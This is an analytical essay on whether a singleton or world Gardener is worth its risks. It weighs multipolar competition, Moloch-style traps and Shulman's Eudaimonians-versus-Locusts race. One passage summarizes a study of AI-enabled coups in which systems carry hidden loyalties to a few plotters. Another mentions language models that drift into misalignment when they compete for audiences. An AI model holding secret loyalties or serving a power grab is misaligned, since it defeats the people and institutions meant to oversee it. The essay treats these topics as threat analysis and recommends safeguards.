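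Copying could also let organizations grow much larger. Carl Shulman, whose argument Bostrom reports, expected selection to favour "superorganisms", groups of uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for their clan. Their members would need little supervision and would not waste time on office politics. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal mind and replace each copy before its opinions drifted. Shulman saw that a government could use this to enforce a liberal constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

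The powers might instead unite by treaty, since all could gain from avoiding war and settling space at a sensible pace. They would first have to make sure nobody cheated. Lie detectors might help, but a leader could order subordinates to break the treaty and then erase the memory of giving the order. For the most important agreements, the powers might need an independent agency strong enough to enforce the terms against any of them, and Bostrom argues that this agency would in effect have to be a singleton.

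Dividing the gains could be difficult too. If one power could irrevocably commit to rejecting any deal that gave it less than 99%, the others would have to choose between 1% and nothing. They could protect themselves by committing first to refuse unfair offers, but two powers with incompatible commitments might end up at war.

Bostrom does not conclude from these arguments that anyone should create a singleton. He opens the chapter by recalling how dangerous a single dominant machine could be, and says that the outcome would depend almost entirely on its values. He closes by arguing that a multipolar world might only add coordination failures to the original problem of controlling the machines, and returns to the question of how to make one superintelligent machine safe. He is advising researchers on which problem to work on, and gives no reason to prefer a singleton whose values nobody knows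 how to choose.

### Weighing a good singleton against a bad one

Suppose a good singleton scores 1, an uncoordinated future 0.1 and a bad singleton 0. If *p* is the chance that a new singleton turns out good, creating one has an expected score of *p*, so it is better than staying uncoordinated when *p* is above 10%. This threshold is low because an uncoordinated future scores only slightly higher than a bad singleton.

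If a bad singleton scores −1 because its subjects' lives are worse than nothing, creating one is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. That is more than 0.1 only if *p* is above 55%. In general, if an uncoordinated future scores *u* and a bad singleton scores *b*, creating one pays when

*p* > (*u* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

The table gives the chance of a good singleton needed in other cases.

| Uncoordinated future | Bad singleton scores 0 | Bad singleton scores −1 | Bad singleton scores −10 |
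|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (much of value survives) | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 0.1 (little of value survives) | 10% | 55% | 92% |
| −0.5 (mostly suffering) | any chance | 25% | 86% |

The scores are invented, but they show how people who agree about evolution can still disagree about singletons. If the worst tyranny would be ten times as bad as a good singleton is good, even the treadmill world in the bottom row would not justify much risk of one.

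The singleton hypothesis complicates the comparison because a world that doesn't create a singleton now may still get one later. Suppose the chance of this is 60%, and a later singleton is as likely to be good as bad. If a good singleton scores 1, a bad one 0 and an uncoordinated future 0.1, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. Creating a singleton now is then better than waiting only if it has more than a 34% chance of being good, up from 10% if no later singleton were possible. If a bad singleton scores −1 instead, the required chance falls slightly, from 55% to 52%. If a singleton were certain to form eventually, the choice would depend, on these scores, only on whether one created now would be more likely to be good than one that formed later.

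### Could a tyranny last forever?

The economist Bryan Caplan examines the worst case in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long, and Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. He thinks Hitler could probably have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while millions starved.

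In Caplan's account, the weak point of totalitarian regimes was succession. Khrushchev, Deng Xiaoping and Gorbachev each moderated the system they took over, probably mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could close its borders to keep future leaders from making such comparisons, but it would then miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would avoid this problem because there would be no freer countries or rivals.

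Technology might solve the succession problem as well. A regime could breed loyal citizens or use brain scans to keep secret doubters out of the party. It could also extend its leader's life. Caplan finds it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had been able to keep them in peak condition.

This is a lot to infer from a handful of regimes. Stalin's successors also had a personal reason to end the terror, since it could have killed them, and a world tyrant's inner circle would have the same reason. The outside world can even help a dictator. When Caplan summarized his argument at Econlib (2005), a reader, Herb Kahler, pointed out that a would-be world despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for seizing extraordinary powers.

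Bostrom had suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, but he worried that it might later become totalitarian, with no free country left outside it.

Caplan also gave probabilities, though he stressed that they were guesses. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. These figures imply at most a 20% chance that only one country will remain, since 25% of 20% is already 5%. Yet he writes that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. The two statements are consistent only if most countries would continue to exist under it, at least in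 name, as they do in the European Union.

In the earlier calculation, whether a singleton is worth a 25% risk of tyranny depends on how bad tyranny would be. If the other 75% of cases are good and an uncoordinated future scores 0.1, a singleton is still the better choice unless tyranny scores below −2.6. Someone who values competition between governments as much as Caplan does might score an uncoordinated future at 0.5, which would raise the limit to −1. Both results are biased in favor of a singleton, because they count every world government that avoids lasting totalitarianism as a good one. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make its score negative, but he doesn't say how much worse.

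Caplan and Bostrom also disagreed about whether a technological breakthrough could let one country take over the world. Caplan thought it highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the discovery too quickly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, study a smaller first step, in which a few people, or just one, use advanced AI to seize their own country. They note that even dictators now depend on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants. AI could do that work and remove the need for human supporters.

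Forethought, which published the study, lists three ways this could happen. Leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts in areas like weapons development, strategy and hacking. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and even established democracies would be at risk.

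A coup in one country would not create a singleton, and other countries could still put pressure on the new regime. But Caplan saw one weakness of earlier tyrannies in officials who lost faith after seeing how people lived abroad, and a regime staffed by loyal machines would not have that weakness. If the country also led the world in AI, its rulers might be well placed to extend their power beyond its borders.

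To reduce the danger, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects check their systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced ones with several parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These safeguards divide control, so they would be hard to combine with a singleton that relied on one set of loyal machines, like the enforcers Forethought proposed in 2026 for every space probe. A world government could divide control among its own institutions, but no outside power could make it keep doing so.

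## Alexander's 2014 essay on Moloch

Bostrom left open whether anyone should try to create a singleton. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) argues that someone should, because nothing else can save what people value. He posted the essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014. One version opens by listing what he had been reading that month: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a poem by Allen Ginsberg and a piece by the philosopher Nick Land. He thought all three were trying to express the same idea.

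### A god that nobody worships

Moloch is the god to whom the ancient Carthaginians are supposed to have sacrificed children. In the second part of Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, he stands for the prisons, factories and armies of modern civilization. Many commentators take him to mean capitalism, which Alexander thinks is only part of the meaning. Alexander uses Moloch to argue that nobody keeps things the way they are, even though everyone hates them. Picturing the system as a demon makes it easier to see that there is no one in charge to persuade or overthrow.

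Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, fails to enforce it or speaks against it. The citizens obey because they fear one another. They would all be free if they stopped together, but nobody dares to stop first.

Alexander then turns to more realistic cases and gives fourteen examples of what he calls multipolar traps. One is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. An owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699 each.

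If *n* farms have no filter, each earns 1,000 − *n* dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *n*. Any owner gains $299 by switching off their filter, whatever the others do, so eventually no farm uses a filter and none makes a profit.

In another example, rats reach an island full of food, where they live at leisure and make art. They breed until there are 10,000 rats and food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, until eventually no rat makes art. Sects that limit their families or try to save the island's nuts die out in the same way.

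A more familiar case is competition for houses in good school districts. Once some couples take a second job to bid more, others have to do the same. Everyone ends up with the house they would have had anyway, but with less time for their children.

Alexander finds the same principle in all of these. People compete for some X, and one of them discovers that giving up something else of value brings more X. Those who do the same prosper, and the rest fall behind or die out. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without the thing they gave up. This repeats until nobody can think of anything else to sacrifice.

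In the last four examples, competition is too weak to ruin anyone, but incentives still keep a bad arrangement in place. Scientists might all prefer stricter statistics, for example, but the first to adopt them will have fewer exciting results to publish.

The examples are less alike than the principle suggests. The fish farmers all want clean water but fail to cooperate. The rats undergo selection, and the foragers who take over may not miss art.

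### What has held competition back

If traps like these are so common, it is surprising that so much art, leisure and kindness has survived. Alexander offers four explanations.

One limit on competition is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks people today are in a similar position. He uses Hanson's term "dream time" for our era, in which people can make room for philosophy and love without being driven out by rivals who give them up.

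Physical limits also help. A slave owner who gave his slaves no food or sleep would get less work out of them, so cruelty is profitable only up to a point. Human reproduction is slow, which limits groups that try to outbreed everyone else. Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favours very large families, calculated that it could grow from 2% of the population to half within three generations if its families had eight children each while others had two. The arithmetic is correct, because the movement's ratio to everyone else would quadruple each generation. But the movement admits in its own article that 80% of very religious children leave the church. At that rate, an average of only 1.6 of a couple's eight children would stay, too few to replace their parents, and the movement would shrink. It would need to keep more than a quarter of its children to grow.

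Sometimes competitors win by giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let its coffee get too bad or Americans will stop buying it, and it can't treat its workers too badly or they will leave. Alexander calls this arrangement fragile. If the owners find a pesticide that raises yields but slowly poisons customers without their knowledge, competition will push them to use it. Competition also fails to protect things that neither customers nor workers care about, such as a rare bird that nests on the plantation.

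The last restraint is coordination, which Alexander considers the only good reason for hope. Coordination needs an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments have both, as do schools that punish cheating and students who shun cheats. But the people who run these institutions also compete for votes, jobs and status, so they fall into traps of their own.

### Why technology might remove the restraints

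New technology creates new opportunities to trade something of value for a competitive advantage, and Alexander expects it to wear down all four restraints.

Drugs that reduce the need for sleep would weaken the physical limits on how hard people can work, and robots would remove those limits. Copying minds would end the limit on reproduction and use up the spare resources, as Bostrom had argued. A plantation owner with robot pickers would have no reason to keep workers happy, and people without wages would not matter as customers either. Democracy might fail in a similar way if parties became so good at propaganda that they could win votes without governing well.

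The claim about physical limits rests partly on history that other writers dispute. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who thought that the harsh slavery of the American South was probably inefficient. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, Artir's reply on the blog Nintil, cites Robert Fogel's finding that it was efficient. If Fogel is right, physical limits have protected people less than Alexander supposed, which makes his fears more reasonable.

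Alexander gives less support for the claim that coordination will fail, although his conclusion depends on it most. He accepts that the internet helps people organize, but he mentions untraceable ways of selling things, which no government could stop, and argues that a superintelligence would have more power than everyone else combined. He doesn't weigh these against the technologies Bostrom had listed that could make agreements easier to enforce, such as better surveillance and reliable lie detection.

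Alexander thinks that, without an extraordinary effort, the future will end in one of two ways. A superintelligent machine might pursue an arbitrary goal, such as making paper clips, and use up everything else. Or uploaded minds might compete until they had edited art, love and finally consciousness out of themselves, leaving the uninhabited society Bostrom describes.

Bostrom had suggested in *Superintelligence* that even if almost the whole universe went to some other purpose, people could keep one galaxy with almost no loss to that purpose. Alexander replies that competition will not leave us "even one lousy galaxy", because a blind process can't make a deal. Although the process can't make deals, the competitors can, through property rights and treaties, so the question is still whether anyone can enforce them.

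### Why a wall would not be enough

Land calls the forces that reward some societies and destroy others "Gnon", a scrambled acronym for "Nature and Nature's God". He thinks people should obey these forces instead of, for example, spending resources on those who could not survive alone. Alexander believes that Land understood the process but overlooked the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Whatever wins the competition could therefore be highly intelligent and still worthless.

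Another blogger, Warg Franklin, wanted to control four forces instead of obeying them: capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas. He proposed that a community wall itself off from them, if only locally, under a strict hierarchy and strong traditions. Alexander admires this diagnosis but says the wall would fail. Outsiders would go on competing, and could destroy the community with their armies, diseases, ideas or cheaper goods. The community could accept defeat, compete too, or spend more and more on its defences.

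This is a smaller-scale version of Bostrom's 2004 argument about rival powers, and it has the same weakness, since a community could survive if defending itself took few enough resources. Alexander asserts that no barrier can keep out all competition, but doesn't show that the competition that gets through must destroy the community.

If no local refuge from competition can last, the remedy has to apply everywhere. Alexander calls the opposite of a trap a garden, in which a single gardener decides what grows. He concludes that "the only way" to stop competition from eroding human values is to install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for those values.

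Alexander takes from *Superintelligence* the idea that it may soon be possible to suppress all competition for good. Machines smarter than people could design still smarter machines, and the process might run so fast that one machine got far enough ahead of everyone else to do this. If several machines reached that stage together, Alexander thinks we would be "super-doomed".

The essay also answers a blogger called Hurlock, who had attacked Franklin's plan as naive and accused people who think this way of wanting to rule the universe. Alexander admits the charge, but he wants humanity, or something that respects it, to rule, rather than himself. He thinks the real hubris is to expect that those who submit to the forces of competition will come to no harm.

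### A conditional becomes a goal

Bostrom argued in 2004 that if unchecked evolution was leading to a bad outcome, only a singleton could prevent it, but he did not claim to know whether evolution was heading that way. Alexander, by contrast, expects better technology to erode value, so he treats creating a singleton as a goal to work for and not just a possibility to study.

Alexander also has a narrower idea of the singleton than Bostrom, whose concept included a democratic world republic, a stable alliance and even a shared moral code. Alexander mentions that an effective world government would end arms races, but he settles on a superintelligent machine with human values as the remedy. He does not explain in the essay why the looser kinds would fail.

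Earlier in the same essay, Alexander is much less sure about central control. He thinks the best argument for monarchy is that a monarch has already won every competition and so doesn't have to sacrifice anything to win. But a country with one ruler depends on that person's whims, and he cites the emperor Caligula as an example. With central control "you risk Stalin", he writes, and without it you fall into every trap. He calls the choice "a really hard problem".

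Even the argument for monarchy is doubtful. Several readers objected that a king must keep his generals and officials loyal, so he never stops competing. Nintil adds that kings also compete with other kings, so the argument could apply only to a monarch of the whole world. A superintelligent machine might need neither allies nor officials. That would make Alexander's Gardener more secure, but it would also make a machine that served a tyrant more secure.

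Alexander doesn't explain why the Stalin problem would not apply to the Gardener. He could answer that a machine with human values wouldn't be a Stalin, but this assumes that its builders succeed in giving it those values. If they fail, they may get the paper-clip machine, which would also be a singleton and is one of the two disasters he fears.

How much this matters depends on what failure would look like. If unrestrained competition would leave nothing of value, a universe of paper clips would be no worse, and any chance of a good Gardener would be worth taking. But if failure meant a lasting tyranny as bad as a good Gardener is good, the chance of success would have to be greater than 50%.

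### What a little altruism can do

In a reply to the essay, Nintil argues that Alexander reaches the right conclusion from false premises. People are not perfectly selfish, and Nintil claims that assuming 95% selfishness instead of 100% is nearly enough to change the outcome.

Nintil's reply argues that the rule in the country of electric shocks would collapse. Someone at a family dinner could say that the system is absurd. The rest of the family are supposed to kill the speaker, but they wouldn't, because they love each other and they agree. They would soon tell their friends, and the rule would lose its force. Nintil also cites an experiment in which real prisoners often cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. The reply cites some evidence that governments competing to attract business race to the bottom on employment protection, but none for air pollution or environmental certification.

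Suppose each fish farm owner is slightly altruistic and counts a dollar lost by another owner as five cents lost himself. His waste costs him $1 and the other 999 owners $999 in total, so it feels to him like a loss of about $51, still much less than the $300 price of a filter. He would have to value the others' dollars at about 30 cents each before he bought one voluntarily. But even mild concern makes the problem easier to solve, because it lowers the fine needed to keep his filter running from $299 to about $249.

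Nintil proposes a contract in which every owner promises to install a filter, but the promise binds nobody until all 1,000 have signed. An owner who refuses earns nothing because the lake stays dirty, while signing brings $700 a month. A court then fines anyone who switches off a filter.

The contract removes the temptation to wait for others to sign, but it also gives each owner a veto. Nintil notes that one owner could demand a payment *P* from each of the others and end up with 700 + 999*P* dollars. Because the total would still be $700,000, Nintil treats this as a question of how the money is divided. But bargaining can fail altogether. If each owner independently has a 99.9% chance of signing without making demands, the chance that all 1,000 will do so is about 37%.

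The solution also needs a court with power over every farm. Nintil accepts this but argues that many separate institutions can provide such enforcement instead of one government. The farmers can rely on an existing court, but no court could force rival great powers to obey.

Nintil's reply is less convincing about selection. It dismisses Alexander's example of cancer by arguing that cells don't understand incentives, and that a cell that did would not kill the body it lives in. But cancer spreads without any cell understanding anything. Nintil makes a better point about markets, where people can see a shortage coming and prepare for it, which evolution can't do.

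The reply ends by separating problems that someone knows how to solve from those that nobody does, and it puts uploads and superintelligence in the second group. It says that we are mostly safe until those technologies arrive. This is a good answer to Alexander's pessimism about present-day society, but it hardly affects his argument about the far future.

### Competing on more than one front

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, wrote *Moloch* while planning a project on Alexander's problem. He argues that a process that optimizes for one thing doesn't have to sacrifice everything else. Whether it does depends on whether success requires either of two qualities or both.

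Alexander uses elections as an example. If candidates can win on appearance alone, substance will disappear from politics, but if winning takes some of each, competition will preserve both. In an invented numerical example, a candidate has 10 units of effort to divide between appearance, *a*, and substance, *s*. If votes equal 1.1*a* + *s*, the candidate does best by putting all 10 units into appearance, which earns 11 votes. If votes equal *a* × *s*, the candidate does best with an even split, which earns 25 votes, while putting nothing into either quality earns none.

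So even strong competition can preserve several good things at once, but only those that help competitors win, and only as much of each as helps. Elections may keep as much substance as voters notice, which could be less than good government requires. Armstrong's point therefore supports Alexander's third restraint without showing that it will last.

Armstrong argues that it might last because technology spreads information. If a pesticide is poisoning coffee drinkers, journalists would be eager to report it, and customers who learn of it will buy other coffee. Alexander would presumably reply that technology also improves propaganda. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* discusses a related 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou about language models that compete for audiences in areas such as advertising, election campaigns and social media. El and Zou call the result "emergent misalignment".

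Armstrong's most original suggestion is that if engineers could build unconscious workers from parts of uploaded minds without harming anyone, humans and conscious uploads could own those workers and live on what they produced. The workers would be no more tragic than today's machines. They would be much like the workers in Bostrom's uninhabited society, except that conscious beings would still be there to enjoy the wealth. Armstrong thinks a small amount of coordination could turn some nightmare scenarios into much better outcomes.

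In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith similarly distinguishes between those who do the work, the values that direct it, and what those values protect. Parents who hire a security guard for their children don't need to be good at fighting. Similarly, human values could remain competitive when human labour no longer is. Armstrong's proposal would still require owners to keep control of their workers, and it would not stop other owners from growing faster by consuming less.

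### Competition is rarely perfect

Alexander ends his essay on a hopeful note with Elua, a god of art, love and "all soft and fragile things" from a series of novels. Elua ought to have lost long ago but is somehow still here. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2019) thinks Elua's survival deserves far more attention than Alexander gave it.

Mowshowitz goes through all fourteen examples and finds that outcomes are usually better than the traps would imply. Coffee isn't full of poison, and most people caught in Malthusian traps still have lives outside work. Not all countries race to arm themselves either, since the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little on defence.

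Mowshowitz's sequel, *Perfect Competition*, argues that perfect competition would destroy everything except the quality that competitors compete on, and that competition can't be perfect because much of value still exists. In economics, the term describes a market with many buyers and sellers, identical goods, full information, free entry and exit, and no transport costs or trade restrictions. The price in such a market falls to the cost of making one more unit, which leaves sellers nothing to spend on anything else. Real markets rarely come close. When Mowshowitz searched for an example, the top result was farmers' markets, which he had already chosen as an example of highly imperfect competition.

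Some markets are even harsher. Airlines and ride-hailing companies have spent heavily to enter markets they hoped to dominate later. When too many firms do this, none can break even or easily leave.

Mowshowitz adds that very harsh systems tend to break down. People with nothing to spare stop raising children and maintaining infrastructure, so the system collapses at the next unexpected threat and something else replaces it.

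His argument is effective against the view that everything must already be terrible or soon will be. It is less effective against the long-run argument, because selection requires only a lasting difference in growth rates, no matter how imperfect the competition is.

Shocks could change this if they hit the leanest competitors hardest, because keeping something in reserve would then help a type survive. If the leaner type grows 1% faster per generation, it gains on the others by a factor of 2.7 over 100 generations. A disaster once every 100 generations that killed 63% of the leaner type and spared the others would cancel that gain.

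Mowshowitz accepts that this protection may not last, because shocks might stop coming in a static and technologically advanced future. He calls that a huge problem outside the scope of his series. He also says that the hopeful record "won't cut it" against a superintelligent machine. Like Nintil, he disputes Alexander's picture of the present more than his fears for the future.

Alexander later wrote more favourably about competition. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), he uses "Slack", a term he credits to Mowshowitz, to mean the complete absence of competition. Without competition, a few animals might develop eyes by chance, but eyes would never spread through the species. Too much competition also slows improvement, so a species evolves best somewhere in between. By this reasoning, a sensible Gardener would leave some competition in place. But Alexander is describing the balance that produces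 the fittest animals, which is not necessarily the one that best protects art or friendship.

### The wish for total control

*When "yang" goes wrong* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines what it means to want a Gardener. Carlsmith uses "yang" for active control and "yin" for letting things be. He notes that Alexander first treats the choice between tyranny and disorder as a hard problem, but then seems to pick a side. Carlsmith concludes that anyone who wants an unchallengeable power over the universe is willing to risk a tyrant like Stalin.

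He doesn't say that this must be wrong. It depends partly on facts that Alexander didn't establish, such as how much of a disadvantage goodness is in competition and how well beings smarter than humans would coordinate. He also questions Alexander's hope in Elua. If goodness is just one goal among many, it isn't obvious why it should have any special power to survive.

His main worry is a way of thinking that he associates with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and believes also lies behind the wish for a Gardener. In its simplest form, the view is that every agent consists of a set of values and some amount of power. All capable agents seek power, so there is nothing wrong with seeking it, and what matters is whose values win. People who think this way fear a machine that wants to take over the universe, but they want much the same thing for their own side.

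This picture includes little ordinary political caution. People might normally hand power to someone wiser than themselves. But if technology could make everyone equally wise, people would differ only in their values, and most trust their own values more than anyone else's. Carlsmith responds by pointing to the long record of people who tried to improve an economy, a city or an ecosystem by remaking it and did great harm. Many also wanted power or status for its own sake. Societies developed individual rights and checks and balances partly in response to such cases, and he doesn't think good intentions make these protections unnecessary.

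Carlsmith is just as critical of the opposite attitude, which Land expressed by siding with Moloch against Elua. Carlsmith asks whether people who worship strength would still do so if the strong put others in prison camps. He supports some central control, including laws against building biological weapons at home. He distinguishes people who would accept power if it had no moral downside from those who actively try to become dictators.

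This bears on whether anyone should act on Alexander's claim that only a Gardener could preserve human values, though it doesn't refute the claim. A would-be tyrant could use the same argument, and might sincerely believe it.

In the 2025 talk, Carlsmith adds that the Moloch essay doesn't adequately separate two problems. In an arms race or on the polluted lake, everyone loses, so everyone has a reason to accept an enforceable agreement. The second problem is his "locusts", who have no such reason. Because only the locusts have to be restrained against their will, the polluted lake is weak evidence for a Gardener who rules everything.

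How dangerous locusts would be depends on whether they could conquer their neighbours. Carlsmith is wary of people who feel sure that defenders would have the advantage in space. A commenter on the talk thought this advantage about 80% likely, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. If that estimate is right and nothing else goes wrong, a future without a Gardener scores 0.8 on the scale used earlier, where a good singleton scores 1 and a bad one 0. Creating a Gardener would then be worthwhile only if it were more than 80% likely to turn out good, or more than 90% if a bad one scored −1.

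## Shulman's argument that valued ways of life can survive competition

Bostrom and Alexander assume that people who care about art, love or happiness must devote resources to them while competing, and so fall behind rivals who don't. In 2012, Carl Shulman argued that they could do this later. A civilization that wants to fill the universe with good lives has as much reason to claim stars quickly as one that only wants to spread, and it can put off creating those lives until the stars have been claimed.

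### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman imagined two civilizations that start near each other at about the same time, with nobody else in the reachable universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible, and the lives they produce are worth much less or worse than nothing.

If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, little could be done about it. But an even split without waste would be half as good as a universe that belonged entirely to the Eudaimonians. Shulman thought a roughly even split was realistic, because the Eudaimonians could travel at close to top speed until they reached the farthest accessible galaxies, and only then start devoting resources to welfare.

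Selection at the frontier depends on what colonists do there, and the two civilizations behave almost identically until the race ends. In Hanson's 1998 model, stragglers kept chasing the front because he assumed that they shared their ancestors' tastes. Shulman's colonists behave as those ancestors did during the race but plan to do something different afterwards.

The same reply works against Bostrom's argument about rival powers. In the earlier example, the eudaemonic power grew more slowly and had under 1% of the wealth after 1,000 years. If it had invested as much as its rival throughout, it would still have half. Its people would have gone 1,000 years without the life they were trying to protect, which matters a great deal to them but very little to a civilization that expects to last for billions of years.

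Hanson commented that the plan could work for colonists who held a large part of the frontier at the start. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use an oasis for themselves only after it had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the competition. He thought this required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

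### The weight of good intentions

A self-copying probe would need an artificial intelligence, star maps and a technical library. Shulman guessed that these might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), so instructions to eventually create good lives might add only one part in a billion to the data. Since the data would be a small part of the probe's mass, he suggested that the instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four light-days.

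The trillionth is a guess that assumes a heavy probe. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, think that a replicator, the part of a probe that copies itself, might weigh only 30 grams. By their figures, a record of all the connections in a human brain would weigh about a millionth of a gram if stored as densely as DNA. If the Eudaimonians insisted on sending one such record with every replicator, each replicator would be about one part in 34 million heavier. A probe launched with the same energy, at around 99% of the speed of light, would then fall about five light-years behind over 10 billion light-years. That lag is 500 times Shulman's figure but still tiny.

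### When a tiny loss of speed is fatal

The race between the Eudaimonians and the Locusts has an end, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 13 billion light-years away. In an infinite universe without this limit, any loss of speed would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. A penalty of one part in a trillion would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years. They would have been surrounded long before then, though they might keep a region billions of light-years across.

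In the illustration of Hanson's model, colonists who kept half their resources for living fell a full hop, or 20 light-years, behind after about 670 light-years. To stay within one hop of the front for 13 billion light-years, colonists could lose only about one part in 650 million of their speed. Colonists who merely carry instructions can stay that close, while those who live well along the way fall too far behind almost immediately.

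Luck would matter more than differences this small. If the journey takes 13,000 hops of a million light-years each, and the time for each hop varies at random by about a year, two equally fast lineages would typically finish more than a century apart.

The frontier is also a small part of the settled volume at any one time. In a sphere with a radius of 50,000 light-years, the outermost 20 light-years contain about 0.12% of the volume. This offers only limited reassurance, because every settled place was once at the frontier and may still belong to whoever got there first. The outcome therefore depends on how far the Eudaimonians get before they lose their place at the front.

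Suppose the two civilizations share the front equally until the Eudaimonians drop out, after which the Locusts take everything new.

| Distance covered before dropping out | Eudaimonians' share of the final volume |
|---|---|
| 50% of the full radius | 6% |
| 79% | 25% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 100% | 50% |

Because volume grows as the cube of distance, most of the available resources are far away. Eudaimonians who relax halfway give up most of them, so Shulman's plan requires them to be patient almost to the end.

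Eudaimonians wouldn't have to copy everything the Locusts do, though. Locusts behind the front might dismantle whole solar systems for rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up. Eudaimonians would support the front only while it gained resources worth more than those they burned. They could cut back as the universe filled up and fewer unclaimed places remained, and they would have no reason to burn the last oases they settled.

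### Selection for patience

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more general version of the argument in 2013. He argued that anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has an incentive to survive, gather resources and guard against predators, so evolution need not favour selfishness, as people often assume it does. If one person wants a universe of happy people and another wants a universe of copies of himself, the first will compete with the second for control.

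On this account, history has gone differently because animals and people rarely plan that far ahead. An animal that wants food and offspring will multiply without any long-term plan, whereas one that helps others will usually do so at once, to its own disadvantage. People also can't pass on their values reliably. Children form their own values, and as a charitable foundation replaces its staff, it drifts back towards the values of the people it can hire. Machines that plan well and copy their goals accurately would avoid both problems.

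Selection would then favour patience. Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth, but most people spend enough that their wealth grows by 1%, while a patient minority lets its wealth grow by 4%. If the minority starts with 1% of all wealth, it has about 78% after 200 years. Christiano expected this process to put the future under the control of people who care how the world goes in the very long run, and thought their wishes would be closer to most people's stated moral views than to most people's everyday self-interest.

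Christiano also thought that deliberate altruists might create most of the future's value with as little as 1% of its resources. If altruists produced 100 times as much value from each star as anyone else did, they could create about half of all value with 1% of the stars. But the universe would still be about 50 times more valuable if altruists owned every star. Christiano's point therefore answers the fear that nothing of value will survive, but does little to answer Bostrom's complaint about wasted potential.

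### Tomasik's doubts

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that far-sighted altruists might remain competitive, so altruism need not disappear, but he doubts that it would win. Much of today's kindness comes from emotions that nobody planned and that selection could remove. He expects powerful agents to keep cooperating because it helps both sides, but this mutual benefit does not protect compassion for those with nothing to offer in return, such as animals.

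Shulman also questions whether caring about the next million years is much of an advantage over being ruthless and clever about the next ten. Companies and wealthy people already have a strong hold on governments, and he doesn't see how a longer horizon would help anyone displace them. If advanced AI is the route to power, rich egoists will invest in it too. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years also has strong reason to be patient, and in the example above would save as much as the altruists.

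This last objection seriously weakens Christiano's optimism but barely affects Shulman's argument. If patient egoists and patient altruists grow equally fast, selection favours neither, and each keeps roughly the share it started with. Tomasik himself similarly expects the balance between egoists and altruists to look something like the balance among powerful people today. This is partly because he distrusts clever theoretical arguments for dramatic change, which are often easy to construct for opposite conclusions.

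### Keeping values fixed

Shulman's argument fails if the Eudaimonians lose the values they were competing to realize. Bostrom had warned that even slow changes in values add up, and a journey of billions of years gives them plenty of time to do so.

Shulman thought computers could resist mutation far better than living things, because they can compare spare copies and correct errors. Suppose a probe carries three copies of its instructions, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point. If the probe follows the majority, it goes wrong there only when at least two copies have errors. The chance of that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance is about one in 100,000 trillion.

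In 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman took this further, arguing that human-level AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Forethought's scheme for enforcing a constitution with a stored AI system relies on the same idea.

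Checking copies for errors guards against accidental changes in values, but a colony of uploads could still argue itself out of its founders' goals. Tomasik points out that human values change a great deal from one generation to the next, even though selection on them is weak today apart from cases such as religious rules about having children. The Eudaimonians could prevent their values from changing by putting an unchanging machine in charge until the race was over, but they would then be relying on having specified the right goal before they left.

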